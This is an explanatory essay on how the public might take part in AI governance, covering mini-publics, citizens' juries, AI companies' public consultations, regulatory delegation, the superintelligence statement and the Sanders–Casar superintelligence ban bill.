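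Americans are divided over whether they should have a voice in science policy. *U.S. public attitudes on public engagement with scientists* (Mackey, Villanueva and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 7,066 adults in the autumn of 2025. In it, 49% thought public opinion should play an important role in policy on scientific issues, and 51% thought it should not, because the issues are too complex for the average person. About half (51%) agreed that science events should give the public a say in stopping research that crosses moral boundaries, but only 38% agreed that such events should let "people like me" tell scientists that some research is off limits. Some people evidently want the public to have a say but don't want to speak up themselves. A panel of a few citizens acting on everyone else's behalf might suit them.

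### How a mini-public works

A mini-public is a panel whose members are chosen by lot. It usually has between about 20 and several hundred members (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022, *Scaling Up?*).

The organisers typically send invitations to thousands of random addresses, and a small share of people volunteer. A second lottery then picks the members from the volunteers, with quotas to make the panel resemble the population. For example, 10,000 invitations might produce 400 volunteers for 50 places, and 240 of the volunteers (60%) might be graduates, compared with 30% of the country's adults. The organisers would then give graduates 15 places and non-graduates 35. A graduate who volunteered would have a 6% chance of a place (15 ÷ 240), and a non-graduate 22% (35 ÷ 160).

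Quotas can't correct for traits that nobody recorded. For example, people who will give up several weekends to talk about AI are probably more interested in it, or more alarmed by it, than most people are.

The members hear from experts and campaigners, question them, and discuss the issue in small groups, usually with a trained facilitator who stops the loudest people from taking over. They then draft recommendations and vote on them. The results go to a government or parliament, which is almost never bound to follow them.

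### Whether everyone else accepts the result

Germann and colleagues tested how people who had not taken part in a mini-public would react to a decision they opposed. They asked 1,309 people in Ireland for their opinion on a policy, then told each person about an invented decision that went against that opinion, made by either parliament or a referendum. Some respondents also read that a mini-public had considered the issue first, and that the final decision either followed or overturned its recommendation.

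People thought the decision process was fairer, and were more willing to accept the decision, when a mini-public was involved. But the gain was largely limited to cases in which the final decision followed the mini-public's recommendation, and it made no difference whether politicians or voters rejected the recommendation. Most of the gain was among people with little trust in politics, whom governments usually find hardest to win over.

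The government's decision went against every participant's view, so those who read that it had followed the mini-public also learned that a group of ordinary citizens had studied the issue and disagreed with them. Those who read that the government had ignored the mini-public learned that the citizens had agreed with them, which gave them an extra reason to feel cheated. A mini-public may therefore make losing easier to accept mainly when its members have also rejected the loser's view.

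Even a mini-public that the government follows may not always help. Experiments in the Netherlands found that such a mini-public made decisions seem fairer, but in the Italian experiment on inheritance tax, consulting citizens before parliament decided made no difference. A referendum raised acceptance considerably in Ireland and in many of the Swedish experiments. It gives far more people a vote than a mini-public does, but a much smaller share of them have a reason to study the evidence.

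Governments often disregard mini-publics. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate "without filter", but his government rejected 53% of them and watered down or changed another 37%, leaving about 10% intact. In British Columbia, a mini-public proposed a new voting system, which 57.7% of voters supported in a 2005 referendum, short of the 60% the government required. Irish mini-publics had more influence and helped lead to referendums in which voters approved same-sex marriage and legal abortion.

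### Mini-publics on AI

The clearest traceable effect of a mini-public on AI policy is small. In early 2019, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, helped organise two citizens' juries, in Coventry and Manchester, with 18 members each. Over five days, they considered whether an AI system should have to explain its decisions if this made it less accurate. The jurors put accuracy first when AI was diagnosing strokes or matching kidneys to patients. They gave explanations more weight when AI was screening job applicants or making decisions about offenders. The regulator drew on the juries for guidance it published with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020, advising organisations to fit their explanations to the context.

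The juries probably had an influence because the regulator asked them about something it had to decide anyway. By contrast, a campaign group, Connected by Data, convened the People's Panel on AI, so the government had no obligation to reply. The panel's 11 members of the public followed the events around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. They called for a global body to govern AI, with citizens among its members, and for a British system that gave citizens a central role in decisions. Britain still has no legislative framework for frontier AI.

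Timing can also limit a panel's influence. In early 2024, 60 Belgians chosen by lot spent three weekends discussing what Europe should do about AI, but negotiators had already agreed on the EU's AI Act the previous December.

### Consultations run by AI companies

A company can act on the public's advice faster than a government can, because it controls the model. In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out ways for the public to help decide how AI systems should behave, which it called "democratic inputs to AI". It said from the start that it did not intend the results to be binding, at least for now.

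Anthropic trained a model on the public's advice the same year, in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. A constitution here is a list of principles that a company uses to train a model. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The two organizations left out statements that divided the participants. The model trained on the remaining rules showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own constitution, and did about as well in language and mathematics. When Anthropic launched its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights.

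In August 2025, OpenAI reported on a survey in which more than 1,000 people in several countries ranked possible chatbot answers. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It changed some passages where the public disagreed and left others unchanged. Anthropic's own staff, with comments from outside experts, wrote the new constitution that the company published in January 2026.

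In both companies' exercises, the company chose the question. Members of the public could influence how a chatbot answers, which might well improve the answers, but the company did not ask them whether it should train a more capable model or how much risk it should take.

The results weren't binding either. The company decided which suggestions to adopt, and a participant who disagreed had nobody to appeal to.

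Outsiders can partly check whether a company has kept its word. They can compare a published constitution with what participants asked for, and see whether the chatbot follows it in conversation. But they can't see how the company trained the model, or how its staff weighed the public's wishes against cost and competition. An independent body with access to the training records could check both, as outside evaluators do with safety claims.

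Companies still have good reason to run such consultations, since people in different countries want different things from a chatbot and its makers may not guess what those are. But improvements in the chatbot's behavior after a consultation are poor evidence that people who never took part accept the company's right to set its rules.

### Goals from a legislature, details from a regulator

Elected politicians can set the goal and the acceptable risk, leave a specialist agency to apply them, and keep the power to review the result. American food law shows how this can work. In 1958, Congress prohibited any food additive that had caused cancer in people or animals, which in effect set the acceptable risk at zero. In 1977, the Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban saccharin after rats fed large amounts of it developed bladder tumours. Dieters and people with diabetes protested, and within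 months Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. Congress dropped the label requirement in 2000, after scientists found that the process that caused the tumours in rats doesn't occur in people.

The agency had applied the rule correctly, but many voters disliked its effects, and their elected politicians could change it. Correcting a rule this way is harder if a mistake does permanent damage in the meantime. Blocking a saccharin ban for 20 years turned out to be harmless, but this was partly luck.

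Congress sometimes also lets the agency decide how much risk is acceptable. American law requires nuclear plants to provide "adequate protection" but doesn't give a number. In 1986, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that a plant's accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden death that people living nearby face from all other accidents. Congress could likewise let an AI agency choose its own number.

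A law can force politicians to reconsider how AI is overseen. A Senate bill from September 2025 would have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems. According to Quiver Quantitative's *S. 2938*, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for long-term oversight within 360 days, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. This would give the public's representatives a regular chance to change course, but it would also let opponents end the programme by doing nothing. The bill's text, as introduced in the U.S. Senate, counts an open-source release as deployment, which is sensible because reviewing a model after it has been published would be too late.

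Less is known about whether a right to reopen a decision makes the losing side more willing to accept it. According to *It's Not Over When It's Over?* (de Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson, 2022), research on acceptance has focused mostly on what happens before a decision.

### Two conditions for lifting a ban

The superintelligence statement of October 2025 would give the public more direct control. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in", as quoted by Hardin. Neither scientists nor the public could lift the ban alone. One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures.

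This division of labour is attractive because scientists would judge whether superintelligence was safe and the public would judge whether it was worth having. But the second condition, public support, matters only if people don't simply follow the scientists. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. If all of them dropped their objections once scientists agreed, public support would follow almost automatically. The condition would protect people who still objected, for example because they feared for their jobs or thought no company should have so much power.

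The statement is a single sentence, so it doesn't define either condition. A law would have to specify which scientists count and what share of them must agree. Agreement among 90% of AI researchers might be easier to reach than agreement among 90% of those who specialise in safety. The law would also have to specify which public counts. The signatories come from several countries, but the poll that accompanied the statement covered only Americans.

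An opinion poll would be a poor test of public support for lifting the ban, because people who wanted it lifted could repeat the poll until it showed a majority. Suppose 48% of the public wants to lift the ban, and the law requires a majority in one poll of 1,000 people. Sampling error alone gives each poll about a 10% chance of showing more than 50%. With a new poll every month, the chance of at least one majority within a year is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. A referendum would be harder to manipulate this way, but the United States has no procedure for holding a national one, so the decision would probably go to Congress.

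### The bill by Sanders and Casar

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The act would permanently ban AI systems that match or exceed human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The ban would also cover systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

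The bill would also pause less extreme systems, those trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department. They would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

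In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from his Senate office, Sen. Bernie Sanders says that the American people, and people throughout the world, must determine the future of humanity. The sponsors' summary describes no direct way for them to do so. The department's advisory board would consist of AI experts, and the public would have to rely on Congress and the president. The bill also differs from the superintelligence statement in its conditions. Its ban on superintelligence is permanent, so even full scientific agreement and overwhelming public support would not lift it unless Congress changed the law. The pause on other systems could end without scientific agreement or public support.

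The president and the Senate would control how long the pause lasted, because the president nominates a cabinet department's secretary and the Senate confirms them. A president who disliked the pause could appoint people quickly and have them write weak rules, while one who liked it could leave posts empty for years. An earlier Sanders proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), was tied more closely to elected politicians, since it would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI.

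The bill's definitions have also drawn criticism. The bill prohibits any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits, which are traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that one of these is the capacity to automate AI research, which the sponsors' press release attributed to existing models. Reason is a libertarian magazine that tends to oppose new regulation, but the objection is fair. The sponsors expect the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and nobody knows whether a developer could remove this one without making the model much less useful for other work.

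Almost any ability could lead to superintelligence in some sense, so whoever interprets the phrase will make much of the decision about acceptable risk. A federal court, rather than the new department, could make the final decision on what counts as a precursor, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges should no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

The bill's sponsors respond to advocates of self-regulation by saying it has already failed. They cite earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay work on models they could not make safe, and say the companies have done little to honour them. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported in September that several employees of AI companies had endorsed the bill, though it was unlikely to pass Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, which also wants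 action on superintelligence, preferred a more measured approach. In November, Casar said he wanted a "skinny bill" in the next Congress that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thought some Republicans might support it. The larger bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and doesn't define it, so a narrower one would have to be more precise.

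### Comparing the routes

The routes differ in how much they let the public control and how quickly they work:

| Route | Who decides | What the public controls | Speed | Evidence of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum | Voters | The final answer, but rarely the question | Months | Often raises acceptance, but less than a favourable outcome does |
| Mini-public | A government or parliament, after advice from citizens | Advice from the few who take part | Days to months | Raised acceptance in Ireland, mostly when the final decision followed the advice |
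| Company consultation | The company | Suggestions on questions the company chooses | Weeks to months | Little direct evidence from people who did not take part |
| Legislature and regulator | Politicians set the goal and officials apply it | Who sits in the legislature | Often years to set up, then possibly days | Swedes accepted decisions by politicians and experts about equally |
| Superintelligence statement | Scientists and the public together | A veto on lifting the ban | Slow by design | Most Americans in the sponsor's poll wanted scientific agreement first |

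A country can combine several of these methods. A legislature could ask a mini-public what level of risk people would tolerate, vote on the answer, and have a regulator apply it. The mini-public would give politicians better information about what the public wants than a poll would, and voters could punish politicians for ignoring its answer.

### Delay, capture and unstable opinion

Citizens can help decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and leave a regulator to apply the answer to each release. This addresses the common objection that public involvement takes too long, since an AI company can release several models in the time a government needs to organise a mini-public. The British juries needed only five days for a narrow question.

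Delay is a more serious problem for a pause, because a pause also holds up useful models. Casar himself hopes that AI will produce medical breakthroughs, and if the new department took three years to write its rules, patients might wait three years longer for some of those breakthroughs. Critics of a mandatory American pause say it should wait for an international agreement, since foreign developers could otherwise continue. The bill would direct the government to seek such agreements, but the pause would begin without them. Whether that is wise depends largely on how far behind foreign developers are and how likely they are to pause too.

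Another objection is capture, in which companies gain control of the body meant to oversee them. A company already controls any consultation it runs itself. A new AI department would be vulnerable because it would have to recruit people who understand frontier models, many of whom would come from the companies and might hope to return. Congress could make them wait two years before going back, though this would deter some of the best candidates. Higher salaries and public funding for independent research would help more in the long run.

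Members of a mini-public would be harder for lobbyists to cultivate, because nobody knows who they will be until the lottery and they have no careers in the field to protect. But they depend on whoever writes the briefing papers and picks the witnesses. To limit this influence, the organisers can publish everything the members read and let opposing sides each choose some of the witnesses. The government can still capture the process by restricting the panel to a harmless question. If members may discuss only how to label AI-generated pictures, they can't recommend a pause, however independent they are.

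The last objection is that public opinion on AI is too unstable to follow, since many people haven't thought about the subject. Mini-publics partly solve this by giving members time to learn, but everyone else's opinions stay as they were. A panel might conclude after four weekends that a risk is acceptable, while the rest of the country might still find it unacceptable. The panel's members would then be better informed than the public but less representative of its views.

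A change in public opinion doesn't always reflect ignorance. Americans who wanted AI companies to move faster last year, but slower after a serious accident, may have learned something from the accident. A legislature can allow for both ignorance and learning by making some decisions harder to reach than others. For example, it could require two votes several months apart before anyone may release a model that nobody could later withdraw.
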